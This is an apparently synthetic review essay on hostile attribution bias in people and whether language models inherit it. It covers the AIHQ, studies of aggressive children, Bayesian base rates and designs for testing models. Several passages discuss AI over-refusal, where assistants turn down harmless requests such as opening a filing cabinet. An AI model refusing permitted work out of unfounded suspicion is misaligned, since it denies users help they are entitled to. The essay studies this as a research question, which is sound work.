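# Hostile readings of human motives in language models, and whether they come from training text

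## Hostile attribution in people, and the argument that models inherit it

To study how people judge one another's motives, psychologists use very short stories that leave the motive out. In one, a person three weeks into a new job sees a colleague on the street, walks up and starts to say hello, but the colleague passes by without a greeting. The colleague may have been lost in thought, may not have recognized the newcomer outside the office, or may have meant the snub.

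A hostile attribution is a judgement that someone acted in order to harm, humiliate or exploit another person, such as deciding that someone meant to snub you. Everybody makes such judgements, and they are often right. Hostile attribution bias is the habit of making them more often than the evidence supports, or more often than a stated comparison group does.

An assistant built on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of human writing, also has little evidence of its users' motives. A user who asks how to open a locked filing cabinet seldom says why. One suspicion is that such systems attribute bad motives to users when the reason is missing, and that they learned to do this from human writing. The central concept and most of the tests for this idea come from four decades of research on people, mainly aggressive children.

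### From aggressive boys to six steps of social judgement

The term dates from 1980, when Nasby, Hayden and DePaulo showed photographs of people to aggressive boys aged 10 to 16. A subgroup of the boys consistently saw hostility in the pictures, even where the cues were ambiguous or benign. In the same year, Kenneth Dodge studied provocations by other children in *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (1980). Research of this kind found that when a peer's intent was unclear, aggressive boys were more likely than other boys to think the peer had provoked them on purpose. As a graduate student in the 1970s, Dodge had run a randomised trial that trained rejected, aggressive 12-year-olds to see things from other people's point of view, hoping they would then interpret their peers' actions more kindly.

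Nicki Crick and Dodge gave the finding a place in a larger theory in 1994. Their model of social information processing divides a reaction to another person into six steps, which the colleague on the street can illustrate:

1. Taking in the cues: the colleague's averted eyes, the phone in one hand, one's own flush of embarrassment.
2. Interpreting them, which includes deciding what the colleague intended.
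3. Settling on a goal, such as keeping the peace or getting even.
4. Thinking of possible responses.
5. Weighing those responses and choosing one.
6. Acting.

People attribute intent in the second step, but the other steps can distort the attribution or make it worse. Someone who notices the averted eyes but misses the phone will be interpreting skewed evidence. If a person can think of only one response to a snub, they will give that response even if they are still unsure about the intent.

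According to the theory, harsh parenting and rejection by peers teach some children to expect hostility. The theory also holds that the bias lasts because these children retaliate, which brings them more bad encounters and fewer chances to find out that they were wrong.

### How the tests work

A typical test presents several short stories in which someone causes a bad outcome and their intent is unclear. In *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*, Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015) asked children to imagine walking to school in new shoes when another child bumps them from behind into a puddle. Tests differ mostly in their answer format.

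In the forced-choice format, the child picks an explanation from a list. Dodge and colleagues offered two options, that the act was accidental or that it was deliberate. *High quality implementation of 4Rs + MTP increases classroom emotional support*, an evaluation of a school programme, used four options for each story, two benign (e.g. the ball slipped) and two hostile (e.g. the other student was being mean). The score is the share of hostile picks.

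Rating scales let a respondent treat several explanations as possible at once. The children in *Capturing mechanisms of change* answered "Did he intend to be mean?" on a scale from 1 to 10. In *Hostile attribution bias and angry rumination* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2019), 941 Chinese undergraduates rated hostile interpretations of eight scenarios from 0 ("not at all likely") to 3 ("very likely").

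Some researchers ask an open-ended question about why the other person acted as they did, then code the answer. Van Dijk, Poorthuis and Malti (2017) used this method with Dutch children aged four to nine in *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*. In 37 per cent of cases, the answer did not indicate whether the child thought the intent was hostile, so the interviewer followed up with a forced-choice question.

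The question format probably affects how much hostile attribution a study finds. Van Dijk and colleagues coded 15 per cent of answers as hostile, whereas Dodge and colleagues, who used a forced choice, found 38.5 per cent. *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood* reports hostile attribution in just over two-thirds of four-year-olds in a Brazilian birth cohort. These figures can't be used to rank the three groups, because the children's ages and the stories differ, and the Brazilian figure counts children while the other two count answers. But the Brazilian researchers suspected that their closed question, whether the character was mean or not, drew "mean" answers that an open question would not have drawn. The word "mean" suggests a reading that a child might not have reached alone.

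### The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire

Many studies of adults use the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ), which Combs, Penn and colleagues (2007) designed for research on paranoia. They wrote 25 short stories with bad outcomes and had 200 students rate each from 1 (accidental) to 7 (intentional), with 4 for uncertain. The final version kept the five stories with the highest average ratings (6.25 to 6.55), the five with the lowest (1.31 to 2.22) and the five closest to the midpoint (3.89 to 4.23). "Ambiguous" therefore means that American undergraduates' ratings of a story averaged close to 4. That average can come from readers who are all unsure, or from readers who are sure but disagree.

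The story of the silent colleague is one of the five ambiguous items. *Situational context influences the degree of hostile attributions* (Zajenkowska, Rogoza and colleagues, 2021) gives the wording of the other four: you arrive for an appointment with an important person, who has taken the day off; teenagers at a mall start to laugh as you walk past; a new friend never shows up for lunch; and a friend leaves your phone message unanswered for a week.

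For every story the respondent imagines being the person affected and does five things, from which the researchers make three scores:

- The respondent writes down why the other person acted that way. Two raters mark the reason from 1 to 5 for hostility, and this gives the hostility score.
- The respondent rates whether the act was on purpose (1 to 6), how angry it would make him or her (1 to 5) and how much he or she would blame the other (1 to 5). The mean of the three is the blame score.
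- The respondent writes down what he or she would do about it. Two raters mark the reply from 1 to 5, and this gives the aggression score.

Combs and colleagues tried the questionnaire on 322 students, with these mean scores:

| Stories | Blame | Hostility | Aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Ambiguous | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accidental | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The intentional and accidental stories test whether respondents can tell a clear insult from a clear mishap. The ambiguous stories better reveal differences between people, because suspicious and trusting readers disagree more when the motive isn't obvious. Blame on the ambiguous stories correlated with paranoia at .44, compared with .26 for the intentional stories and .29 for the accidental ones.

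The blame score combines anger with intent, and people get angry with friends who are merely careless, so a high score need not mean that the respondent saw malice. Combs and colleagues justified combining the three ratings by their high correlations, all above .70. The hostility score on ambiguous stories, a purer measure of perceived motive, correlated with paranoia (.29) but not reliably with respondents' own hostile feelings (.12), so at least in students, seeing hostility in others is different from feeling it. Later researchers have often dropped the written answers because, according to Zajenkowska and colleagues, earlier studies had found their measurement properties poor.

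### How closely the bias goes with aggression

Hostile attribution has a modest link with aggression. A 2002 meta-analysis by Orobio de Castro and colleagues found d = 0.35, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*, the 2019 update by Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, pooled 219 effects from 111 studies and 29,272 children and estimated d = 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.33 means that a randomly chosen aggressive child makes more hostile attributions than a randomly chosen non-aggressive child about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link.

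Selective publication does not seem to have inflated the figure, since effects from unpublished data were if anything larger. The effects varied widely, however, and differences between studies accounted for 69 per cent of the variance. The link was weakest in ordinary samples of children (0.27) and stronger in children referred to a clinic for aggression (0.48). Children who were both aggressive and rejected by their peers showed a d of 0.61, compared with 0.30 in samples where researchers measured only aggression.

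The size of the association between hostile attribution and aggression varied widely with the method. It was 0.44 for stories that children read for themselves and 0.23 for videos, but 1.33 for live encounters with a real peer, or about 83 times in 100 on the same bell-curve assumption. Verhoef and colleagues take this as support for the view that hostile attribution affects behaviour when a person is emotionally involved. The evidence is thin, because the figure for live encounters comes from three effects in two studies, with 57 children in total. But almost 98 per cent of the effects in the meta-analysis come from hypothetical stories, so nearly all of this literature rests on what children say about events that did not happen. Among adults, Zajenkowska and colleagues describe the association with aggression as small to medium.

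Dodge and colleagues studied the question across cultures, following 1,299 children from 12 groups in nine countries from about age eight. In the third year, they gave each child ten stories. Children predicted that they would retaliate in 19.6 per cent of cases where they attributed hostile intent, and in 3.7 per cent of cases where they saw an accident. The pattern held in all 12 groups, but the size of the effect is less certain. Those percentages imply odds of retaliation about six times as high after a hostile reading, while the paper's regression, which controls for gender and for differences among children and groups, gives an odds ratio of only 1.46.

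Bias is linked even more weakly to aggression in daily life than to predicted retaliation. Children's bias scores correlated at between .12 and .24 with their own and their mothers' reports of chronic aggression, accounting for at most about 6 per cent of the variance. When earlier aggression was held constant, bias still predicted the children's later reports about themselves, but its link to their mothers' later reports was not statistically significant. Earlier aggression also predicted later bias.

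The groups differed a good deal. Children in Jinan, China, chose the hostile reading for 17 per cent of the stories, and children in Zarqa, Jordan, for 54 per cent. Group differences in bias accounted statistically for part of the group differences in aggression, with exceptions such as Manila, which had the second-lowest bias and some of the highest reported aggression. Dodge and colleagues speculate that parents, schools and local media teach children how much hostility to expect, but they did not test this and acknowledge that their design cannot rule out a genetic explanation.

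### How far it depends on the situation

Hostile attribution is partly stable in a person, with scores six months apart correlating at .61 in Wang and colleagues' sample, but it also varies with the story. Zajenkowska and colleagues gave the five ambiguous AIHQ stories to 271 adults with schizophrenia, 100 with autism and 233 with neither. In the group with neither, the mean blame score was 1.74 for the laughing teenagers and 1.99 for the silent colleague, but 2.62 and 2.63 for the two friends and 2.73 for the important person who took the day off. The effect of the story (a partial eta squared of .226, a measure of explained variance) was nearly three times that of the diagnostic group (.079). People with schizophrenia scored higher than the other two groups on every story except the one about the important person, where their scores did not differ. The gap was widest for the laughing teenagers,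 although people with schizophrenia gave their highest score to the friend who does not call back.

Zajenkowska and colleagues conclude that the relationship between the two people shapes the attribution. That may be true, but each relationship appears in only one of the five stories, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of how serious the slight is. A week of silence, for example, is a bigger slight than a missed hello, whoever commits it.

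Feeling threatened can also strengthen hostile attribution. In Dodge and Somberg's *Hostile attributional biases among aggressive boys are exacerbated under conditions of threats*, 65 boys aged 8 to 10 interpreted filmed encounters in relaxed and threatening conditions, and threat widened the gap in hostile attribution between aggressive boys and the rest. In *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too*, van den Berg and Lansu (2020) played 881 adolescents recorded remarks that varied in wording and tone of voice. Nastier words and a nastier tone made listeners in general more inclined to hear hostility, and aggressive listeners heard more of it than others when the remark was ambiguous.

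A single score for how suspicious someone is leaves out a lot, and a score based on only a few stories can be misleading. The same caution applies to language models, whose answers may depend on the plot, the relationship between the characters and how the question is asked.

### How a language model gets its expectations

Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model. A neural network processes passages from a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing, and predicts the next piece of text, usually a word or part of one. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts and patterns in how people behave, or at least in how people write about their behavior. It can better predict what follows "she walked straight past me" if it has learned what such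 sentences usually lead to.

A base model, the product of pretraining, continues whatever text it is given and has no settled character of its own. It tends to continue the opening of an angry post about a colleague with more anger, and that of an apology with more apology.

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example conversations and on scores that people, other models or automatic checks give its answers. The resulting assistant, which is the system users interact with, answers questions instead of continuing them, keeps a fairly steady manner and declines some requests.

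### The inheritance argument

With these stages in view, the suspicion about models becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Human writing over-represents hostile motives.
2. Pretraining passes this on to the model as a prior about people, meaning what the model expects of people's motives before it has evidence about the individual.
3. Post-training leaves that prior in place.
4. The prior governs how an assistant reads its users and third parties, that is, people it is asked about as opposed to the user it is talking to.

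The first premise is that hostile motives are more common in writing than in life. Someone new to an office might write about the colleague who walked past without a greeting, but probably not about the thirty who said good morning. Complaints, crime reports and thrillers also describe hostile motives. But plenty of writing consists of apologies, advice, obituaries or thanks, so we would have to count to find out whether hostile motives predominate.

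Research on people gives the second premise some support but does not prove it. It suggests that people can learn from their surroundings to expect hostility, and Dodge and colleagues list the media among the possible influences. The better-documented causes, though, are a child's own experiences, such as physical maltreatment, and a model has only written accounts of these. A model also learns from millions of writers, some trusting and some suspicious, so it may form a different expectation for each kind of text instead of one about people in general. Ambiguous vignettes are the natural test, because when a story favours neither reading, the answer depends on what the reader already expected.

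Developers have the most direct influence over whether the third premise is false. Companies train assistants to be courteous and even-handed, and that training could remove a hostile prior, reverse it, or leave it in place but keep it out of the model's answers.

The fourth premise matters most in practice, but the human evidence gives reason for caution. Children's answers to stories predict their aggression only at d = 0.33, so a model's answers to stories may be a poor guide to what it does when a real user asks for something. The effect was larger in live encounters (d = 1.33), so stories may instead understate it. Only tests of how an assistant behaves can show which is true.

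The argument needs all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance. Even if the argument fails, assistants could still read people's motives as hostile. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may teach it to see danger in harmless ones, and that habit would not come from how novelists and newspapers portray people.

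## When reading hostility into behaviour counts as a bias

To show that a person or language model is biased in reading the silent-colleague story, a researcher has to establish that the reader saw hostility, not just something unflattering, and that the reader saw more of it than some standard justifies.

### Four judgements that resemble hostile attribution

People often explain a bad outcome unfavourably without seeing ill will in it. If a friend misses your birthday dinner, you may decide that she was exhausted or is hopeless with dates, without thinking she wanted to hurt you. Selfishness is harder to classify. Suppose a flatmate eats your food because he was hungry and didn't care whose it was. Your loss was not his aim, but the act becomes hostile if he was taking advantage of you, for example because he knew you were too polite to complain.

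Raihani and Bell (2017), in *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, measured selfishness and malice separately. In a game played for real money, one player decided whether to share 50 cents equally with a partner or keep it all. The partner, or an uninvolved onlooker, then rated from 1 to 100 how much the player wanted to earn more and how much the player wanted to reduce the partner's bonus. Nearly 2,400 raters gave average scores of 72.5 for self-interest and 20.5 for intent to harm. Raters with higher scores on a paranoia questionnaire saw more intent to harm but not more self-interest, so asking only whether the motive was bad would obscure the difference between suspicious and trusting people. Onlookers saw about as much harmful intent as partners did, so people, at least, don't have to be the victim to suspect malice.

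People also see intent in accidents, which psychologists call the intentionality bias. If a bus brakes and a man's arm knocks your bag off the seat, you might think he moved it on purpose to make room for someone with a walking stick. You would be mistaking an accident for a deliberate act, but a kind one.

People can mistake an unintended movement for an intentional one even when no hostility is involved. Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, showed 42 people 24 clips each of a mechanism pulling a finger down onto a key. They told the viewers that either the person had pressed the key or a mechanism had pulled the finger down, and the viewers judged 62.5 per cent of the clips intentional. The experiment tested Rosset's theory that people assume intent automatically and need mental effort to see an accident. If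 the theory were right, people busy memorising digits should see more intent, but they did not, in this experiment or in an online repeat with 323 people. Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, found the bias in judgements of simple movements, and less of it in judgements of more abstract actions. The finger result may therefore not carry over to stories about snubs and missed lunches.

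Another habit is to blame a person's character and neglect the circumstances. This habit and hostile attribution can each occur without the other. If a waiter spills soup on you and you conclude that he is clumsy, you have blamed his character without seeing any hostility. If you conclude that he did it on purpose because you had just humiliated him in front of his boss, you have attributed hostility to him but explained it by the circumstances.

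Finally, someone can have a low opinion of people in general and still be charitable about a particular act. A shopkeeper may believe that most people would steal if they were sure of getting away with it. But when a customer who has paid every morning for ten years leaves without paying for his newspaper, the shopkeeper may be certain that he forgot. A low opinion of people may also be correct. *The cynical genius illusion*, using data from about 200,000 people in 30 countries, reports that more competent people were cynical only where their society warranted it, while less competent people were cynical regardless.

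### Biased compared with what?

A researcher can compare a reader's judgements with what the actor intended, with what a rational observer would conclude from the same evidence, or with what a sample of people conclude. The rational observer knows how common the motive is among people in that situation (the base rate) and gives each clue its proper weight.

Most ambiguous vignettes have no true intent to judge a reading against, because the author never decided why the colleague walked past. Even where researchers know the true intent, judging against it can be harsh on someone who guesses sensibly. The viewers of the finger clips had reason to expect both kinds of movement. A viewer who thought there was a 55 per cent chance that a press was deliberate, and had to pick one answer, should have picked "intentional" every time, so a forced choice can make a slight leaning look like a strong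 bias.

The three standards give different answers in a case from Reddit. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked Americans what share of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, defined as one that a classifier predicted nine in ten people would find hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. The average guess was about 43 per cent, but platform data put the figure at 3.1 per cent. Even under the loosest definition that Lee and colleagues tried, the actual share was 33 per cent. Participants in one of the studies also sorted sample comments into toxic and non-toxic and did this well, so they could recognise toxic comments even though they greatly overestimated how many people write them.

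About 3 in 100 active accounts have posted a toxic comment, so a rational observer who knows only that an account is active would put the chance that it has posted one at about 3 per cent. The average American would say about 43 per cent. If the account did post one, the true answer is 100 per cent, and a model's estimate of 5 per cent is badly wrong about that account. But the estimate is nearly right given the information available, and it shows far less suspicion than the average American's. Over many accounts, the rational observer's estimate matches the actual rate, while the average American's is still much too high.

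A model that is less suspicious than people may therefore be more accurate, but it need not be. If the model had answered 15 per cent, its estimate would still have been more charitable than the human sample's, but about five times too high. A model can also be too charitable, and *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) warns that missing malice where people infer it does not make a model an unbiased observer.

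Human judgments also err in different directions depending on the task. According to *Why So Cynical?*, people who watched short videos of strangers underestimated how trustworthy the strangers would be in a money game, even when they were paid for accuracy. The paper attributes this to one-sided feedback, since people discover their mistake when they trust someone who cheats them, but not when they refuse to trust someone honest. When people judge whether a statement is a lie, however, they lean towards belief. Markowitz and Hancock found in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* that people judged 59 to 64 per cent of statements true but were right only 50 to 53 per cent of the time.

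Early models leaned further towards belief and judged 67 to 99 per cent of statements true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They believed speakers less often than other models did, but still more often than people did. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports the opposite leaning from a study led by Michigan State University. AI personas in that study were often better at spotting lies than truths, though results varied with context. None of these rates shows a bias until we know how many of the statements were lies, because believing 90 per cent of statements is about right if a tenth are false but a serious fault if half are.

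A model can also be wrong because it agrees with people. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) had models predict which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at .94 with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average, but only at about .61 with what people chose. People's choices correlated with the rule at .48.

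In a second task, the models had to infer what someone liked from what they had picked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at .97 with people's, because both assume that others choose rationally. GPT-4o therefore did very well when judged against a human sample, even though it was wrong about how people choose. A rational observer who knew how people gamble would have predicted their mistakes. Liu and colleagues did not study malice, but a model could pick up people's mistaken beliefs about one another's malice in the same way.

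### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 people who send an assistant a certain request mean harm. Suppose also that a cue in the wording, such as a wish that nobody find out, is five times as likely to appear in their requests as in everyone else's. All figures in this example are invented.

Among 100,000 senders, 200 mean harm and 99,800 do not. If half the harmful senders use the cue and a tenth of the others do, then 100 harmful senders and 9,980 harmless senders use it. The chance that a sender who uses the cue means harm is 100 in 10,080, or about 1 per cent.

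Only the ratio of the two shares matters. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds before the cue by this ratio, so odds of 2 to 998 become 10 to 998. The rational observer is now about five times as suspicious but still thinks the user is almost certainly harmless. Someone who forgot the base rate and considered only the fivefold ratio might put the chance of harm at five in six. For harm to be as likely as not, harmful senders would have to be 499 times as likely as harmless ones to produce the cue.

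A model that puts the chance at 10 per cent is too suspicious, for at least two possible reasons. It may expect about 22 harmful senders per 1,000 instead of 2. Or it may have the base rate right but treat the cue as about 55 times as likely to appear in a harmful sender's request as in a harmless sender's, instead of five times. The inheritance argument depends on the first error, which is a hostile prior about people, whereas the second is a mistake about wording. A researcher can tell them apart by asking what share of people who send the request mean harm, without mentioning the cue. A model with the hostile prior should answer about 2 per cent, and one that only overrates the cue should answer 0.2 per cent.

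People's suspicion can also depend on how they learn from experience. In *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, researchers fitted a Bayesian model to judgements that 1,754 people made about three partners over 18 rounds of a money game. More paranoid people relied less on a partner's earlier behaviour when judging whether that partner intended harm. An assistant with the same fault might start with a reasonable prior but give too little weight to a user's long and innocent explanation.

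### Why a refusal does not reveal a belief

Whether to help a user depends on more than how likely the user is to mean harm. Let p be the chance that the user means harm, H the harm that a refusal would then prevent, and B the benefit that a harmless user would lose. On average, refusing is better than helping when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × B, or equivalently, when H is more than (1 − p)/p times B. If p is 1 per cent, H must be more than 99 times B for refusing to be better.

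For the locked filing cabinet from the previous section, a ratio of 99 is hard to believe. A harmless user gets their papers back, and refusing a thief prevents little because they can watch a video or use a crowbar. If the request could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, the harm could be many thousands of times the benefit. Refusing could then be right even though the assistant's belief about the user is the same and 99 of every 100 people turned away are innocent.

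McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, work out the general rule. If one error is z times as harmful as the other, a person who reliably takes the better option should act to avoid the more harmful error once its chance exceeds 1/(1 + z). That threshold is 50 per cent when the errors are equally harmful, 10 per cent when one is nine times as harmful, and 1 per cent when it is 99 times as harmful.

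McKay and Efferson's running example is the actor George Clooney in a bar. Suppose he will approach a woman if there is even a 1 per cent chance that she is interested, and he correctly believes that 2 per cent of women are. He will approach every woman he meets and fail 98 per cent of the time. McKay and Efferson use "cognitive bias", in the sense that matters, only for beliefs that depart systematically from those a Bayesian would hold. Clooney is not biased in this sense, because his beliefs are accurate even though he keeps approaching women who are not interested.

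Behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence of belief. McKay and Efferson show that someone may avoid a serious error more often because they think the danger is more likely, because they think the error is more serious, or because they are surer that it is worse than the opposite error. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, add an experiment and a further model. They found that when one error is worse than the other, people's choices shift towards the less serious one, and concluded that the effects of biased thinking on behaviour can be hard to detect.

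An assistant that refuses the filing-cabinet question may overestimate the number of burglars or the damage a burglar could do, or it may be following a developer's rule that gives the same result for any user. Over-refusal (declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one) is therefore a reason to look for hostile attribution, but not proof of it.

A helpful answer also doesn't prove that a model has a good opinion of the user. *Why People Trust* describes people who underestimate how trustworthy others are but still trust strangers at high rates, and attributes this to a sense of social obligation. An assistant trained to be obliging could likewise help users it rates as probably dishonest.

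### Do models discount advice from people with something to gain?

Some suspicion is reasonable. An estate agent who earns a commission has a reason to praise the house, and a buyer who ignores this is naive. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take such motives into account.

Wu and colleagues began with a guessing game for two players. Each player saw pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated the difference between the two numbers. The second player had harder pictures with the same answers and, after a first guess, received a hint. The hint was either advice from the first player, which could be dishonest, or the first player's real answer, which the second player had "spied". GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. Like people, the models moved less towards advice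 than towards spied answers, and they were more easily influenced when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it. When told to reason before answering, however, the models moved further towards both kinds of hint, in three of four cases more than 60 per cent of the way. People had moved 34 per cent of the way for advice and 37 per cent for spied answers.

For a finer test, Wu and colleagues used a rational standard from earlier work by Oktar and colleagues, which treats advice as a choice made for a reason:

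1. The speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards, λ × the listener's reward + (1 − λ) × the speaker's own. A λ of 1 means pure altruism and a λ of 0 pure self-interest.
2. The speaker imagines a listener who takes words at face value, and tends to choose the words that would lead this listener to the action with the best mixed reward.
3. The real listener works backwards by Bayes' rule, asking how likely this speaker would have been to give the same advice if the product were good, and if it were bad.

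A selfish stranger who earns $1,000 when you sign up for a credit card would recommend it whether or not the card is good, so the recommendation should barely change your opinion of the card. The same recommendation from a partner who earns nothing should change it much more.

Wu and colleagues tested the models on recommendations for a credit card, a drug and a house. Each product was recommended by four speakers, who differed in how close they were to the listener, at four levels of payment. The models rated the product from 0 to 100 and separately rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much the payment would matter to the speaker. Wu and colleagues used the last two ratings to calculate the rational standard's predictions, then compared the product ratings with those predictions and with people's ratings. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

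| Model | Correlation with the rational standard | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .91 | .94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | .88 | .92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .85 | .94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .79 | .93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | .72 | .71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | .71 | .86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | .33 | .64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | .61 | .70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | .35 | .55 |
| Gemma 3-4B (small) | .29 | .27 |

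The large models that answered without reasoning at length did well, and their answers were slightly closer to people's than to the rational standard. The reasoning models did worse, especially when they had to advise a user who had received the recommendation. In that role, DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational standard fell from .79 to −.14, so its ratings of the product no longer made sensible use of its own ratings of the speaker. This is a problem for assistants, because much of their work is advising users about what other people have told them.

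These correlations measure whether a model becomes more doubtful in the right places, not how doubtful it is overall. A model that rated every product 20 points too low would score just as well. So could a model that gave every speaker too low a trust rating, because the rational standard starts from the model's own trust ratings. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a general bias in either direction. The study also concerns self-interest, which Raihani and Bell's raters saw far more readily than a wish to harm.

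The models followed the rational standard less closely on real advertisements. Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsor messages from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B. Correlations with the standard fell to between −.01 and .19. The standard itself may explain part of the drop, since a long advert both describes the product and reveals a motive, and a sensible viewer would use both. But when Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking the models to consider the YouTuber's intentions and incentives, all twelve correlations rose, the highest to .31. With that sentence added, in ten of twelve comparisons the models also followed the standard better on the shortest quarter of the adverts than on the longest. In the other two, both correlations were zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in a long advert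 distracts the models from the speaker's motive.

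## How to give ambiguous-intent tests to a language model

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have given the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ) to a language model and scored the model's own answers. Searches of preprint and medical databases found none, although one may exist elsewhere.

The closest match is an experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Introvert*. They gave 200 people and 200 language-model agents five school stories, each with 13 questions based on social information processing theory. In one story, a close friend throws a party and invites your whole group except you. Respondents rated how rejected, disrespected and angry they would feel and whether they would want revenge. They weren't asked whether the friend had meant to hurt them, so we can't tell hurt from suspicion in their answers. Some of the stories also aren't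 very ambiguous. For example, in one, someone you dislike takes your seat in the cafeteria and smirks.

The agents' ratings varied less than people's. Most correlations between the agents' answers to different questions were stronger than .6, while people's answers were only weakly correlated. Thirteen questions may therefore give far fewer than 13 separate measurements of a model.

### One story in three versions

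Researchers have printed AIHQ stories in journal articles, so a model's training text may include them, along with discussion of which answers count as hostile. A model that recognises a story might give the answer that the articles treat as healthy. Newly written stories reduce this risk. Testing the model on both new and published stories gives a rough check, because much more charitable answers to the published ones would suggest that the model had recognised them.

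Language models can write the new stories, as they did for *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where another model then selected the ambiguous ones using a rubric from two psychologists. This is quick, but a story written by a model may already suggest the readings that models tend to give. It would be safer to have people rate the stories as well, as Combs and colleagues did for the AIHQ.

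The AIHQ uses different plots for its accidental, ambiguous and intentional stories, so a clear insult differs from an unclear slight in more than intent. A better design gives each story three versions that differ in one sentence. Here is an invented example: "You and Priya wrote a report together. When she sent it to the client, your name was missing from the cover." The next sentence depends on the version:

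- **Accidental:** "The template had space for only one name and deleted the second."
- **Ambiguous:** "The cover was dark blue, with the client's logo in one corner."
- **Intentional:** "She had told a friend that she wanted the client to forget you."

The sentence about the logo keeps the versions at a similar length, so that the model isn't reacting merely to an extra detail. For the same reason, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* includes an irrelevant detail in one version of its story about a doctor who learns of a colleague's billing fraud, saying that the doctor acted "on a Tuesday afternoon". Another version says that the doctor had not wanted to harm the colleague. If a model gives that version a higher hostility rating, it is probably responding to the word "harm" and ignoring the "not".

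Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used controlled stories to test how 32 models assign responsibility and blame. They built the stories from 11 templates, varying facts such as whether a character acted deliberately or knew of a danger, and randomised names and genders. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on an abandoned building, and it injures workers inside. The general didn't know about the workers, but the platoon leader and the soldier did. Two psychology experts judged each character, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two agreed. This filter suits a test of accuracy, but a test of hostile attribution should not use it, because it would remove the stories that people read in different ways.

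A researcher also needs many stories, because a thousand runs of one story are not equivalent to a thousand respondents. In the billing-fraud study, the model answered as 200 simulated people who differed in age, gender and student status. These details changed the answers so little that the margin of error across respondents was only 0.01 to 0.02, on an index that runs from about 0 to 1. When the researchers instead resampled the 70 everyday events used to calibrate the index, the margins were roughly ten times as wide.

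### The model's role

People who take the AIHQ imagine being the victim. A model can also be asked to imagine that Priya left its name off a report, but this couldn't really have happened to it, so its answer is partly role-play. The researcher can instead make the model an observer, who reads that Priya left Dan's name off, or an adviser to a user who says Priya left their name off and asks why she might have done it.

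The adviser role is closest to what assistants do every day, but it brings in the user's opinion. In *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026), models adopted and extended the teller's interpretation in 13 of 36 answers to first-person accounts (36 per cent) and 7 of 36 answers to similar third-person accounts (19 per cent), a difference that could be chance. Still, an adviser that calls Priya hostile because the user hinted at it may be agreeable rather than suspicious, so the user's message should give no hint, and the researcher should compare all three roles. None of the roles tests whether the model suspects the user, which requires a different kind of test that uses requests instead of stories.

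The prompt in the billing-fraud study assigned the model a persona, such as an 18-year-old woman from Germany. This asks the model to predict someone else's answer, and it could predict a suspicious one even if it would not give one as itself. A test of the model's own reading should therefore include runs with no persona.

### Changing who did it

To test whether a model is more charitable to some people than to others, a researcher can keep the story fixed and change only the person's name or group. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) does this for explanations of success and failure. In one of its stories, a named person of a stated nationality wins a national maths competition, and the model chooses among four reasons: she practised for months, she has a gift for maths, the questions were easy, or she was lucky with the topics. The first two reasons, effort and ability,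 are internal to the person, and the other two are external.

Raj and colleagues took the probability that the model gave to each reason and calculated

d = (effort + ability) − (task difficulty + luck).

Suppose that when a woman wins, a model puts 45 per cent on effort, 15 on ability, 15 on an easy task and 25 on luck (the numbers here are invented). Then d = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If, when a man wins, it puts 45 per cent on effort, 30 on ability, 10 on an easy task and 15 on luck, then d = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The model gives the man more credit for the same win. After a failure, a higher d means more blame.

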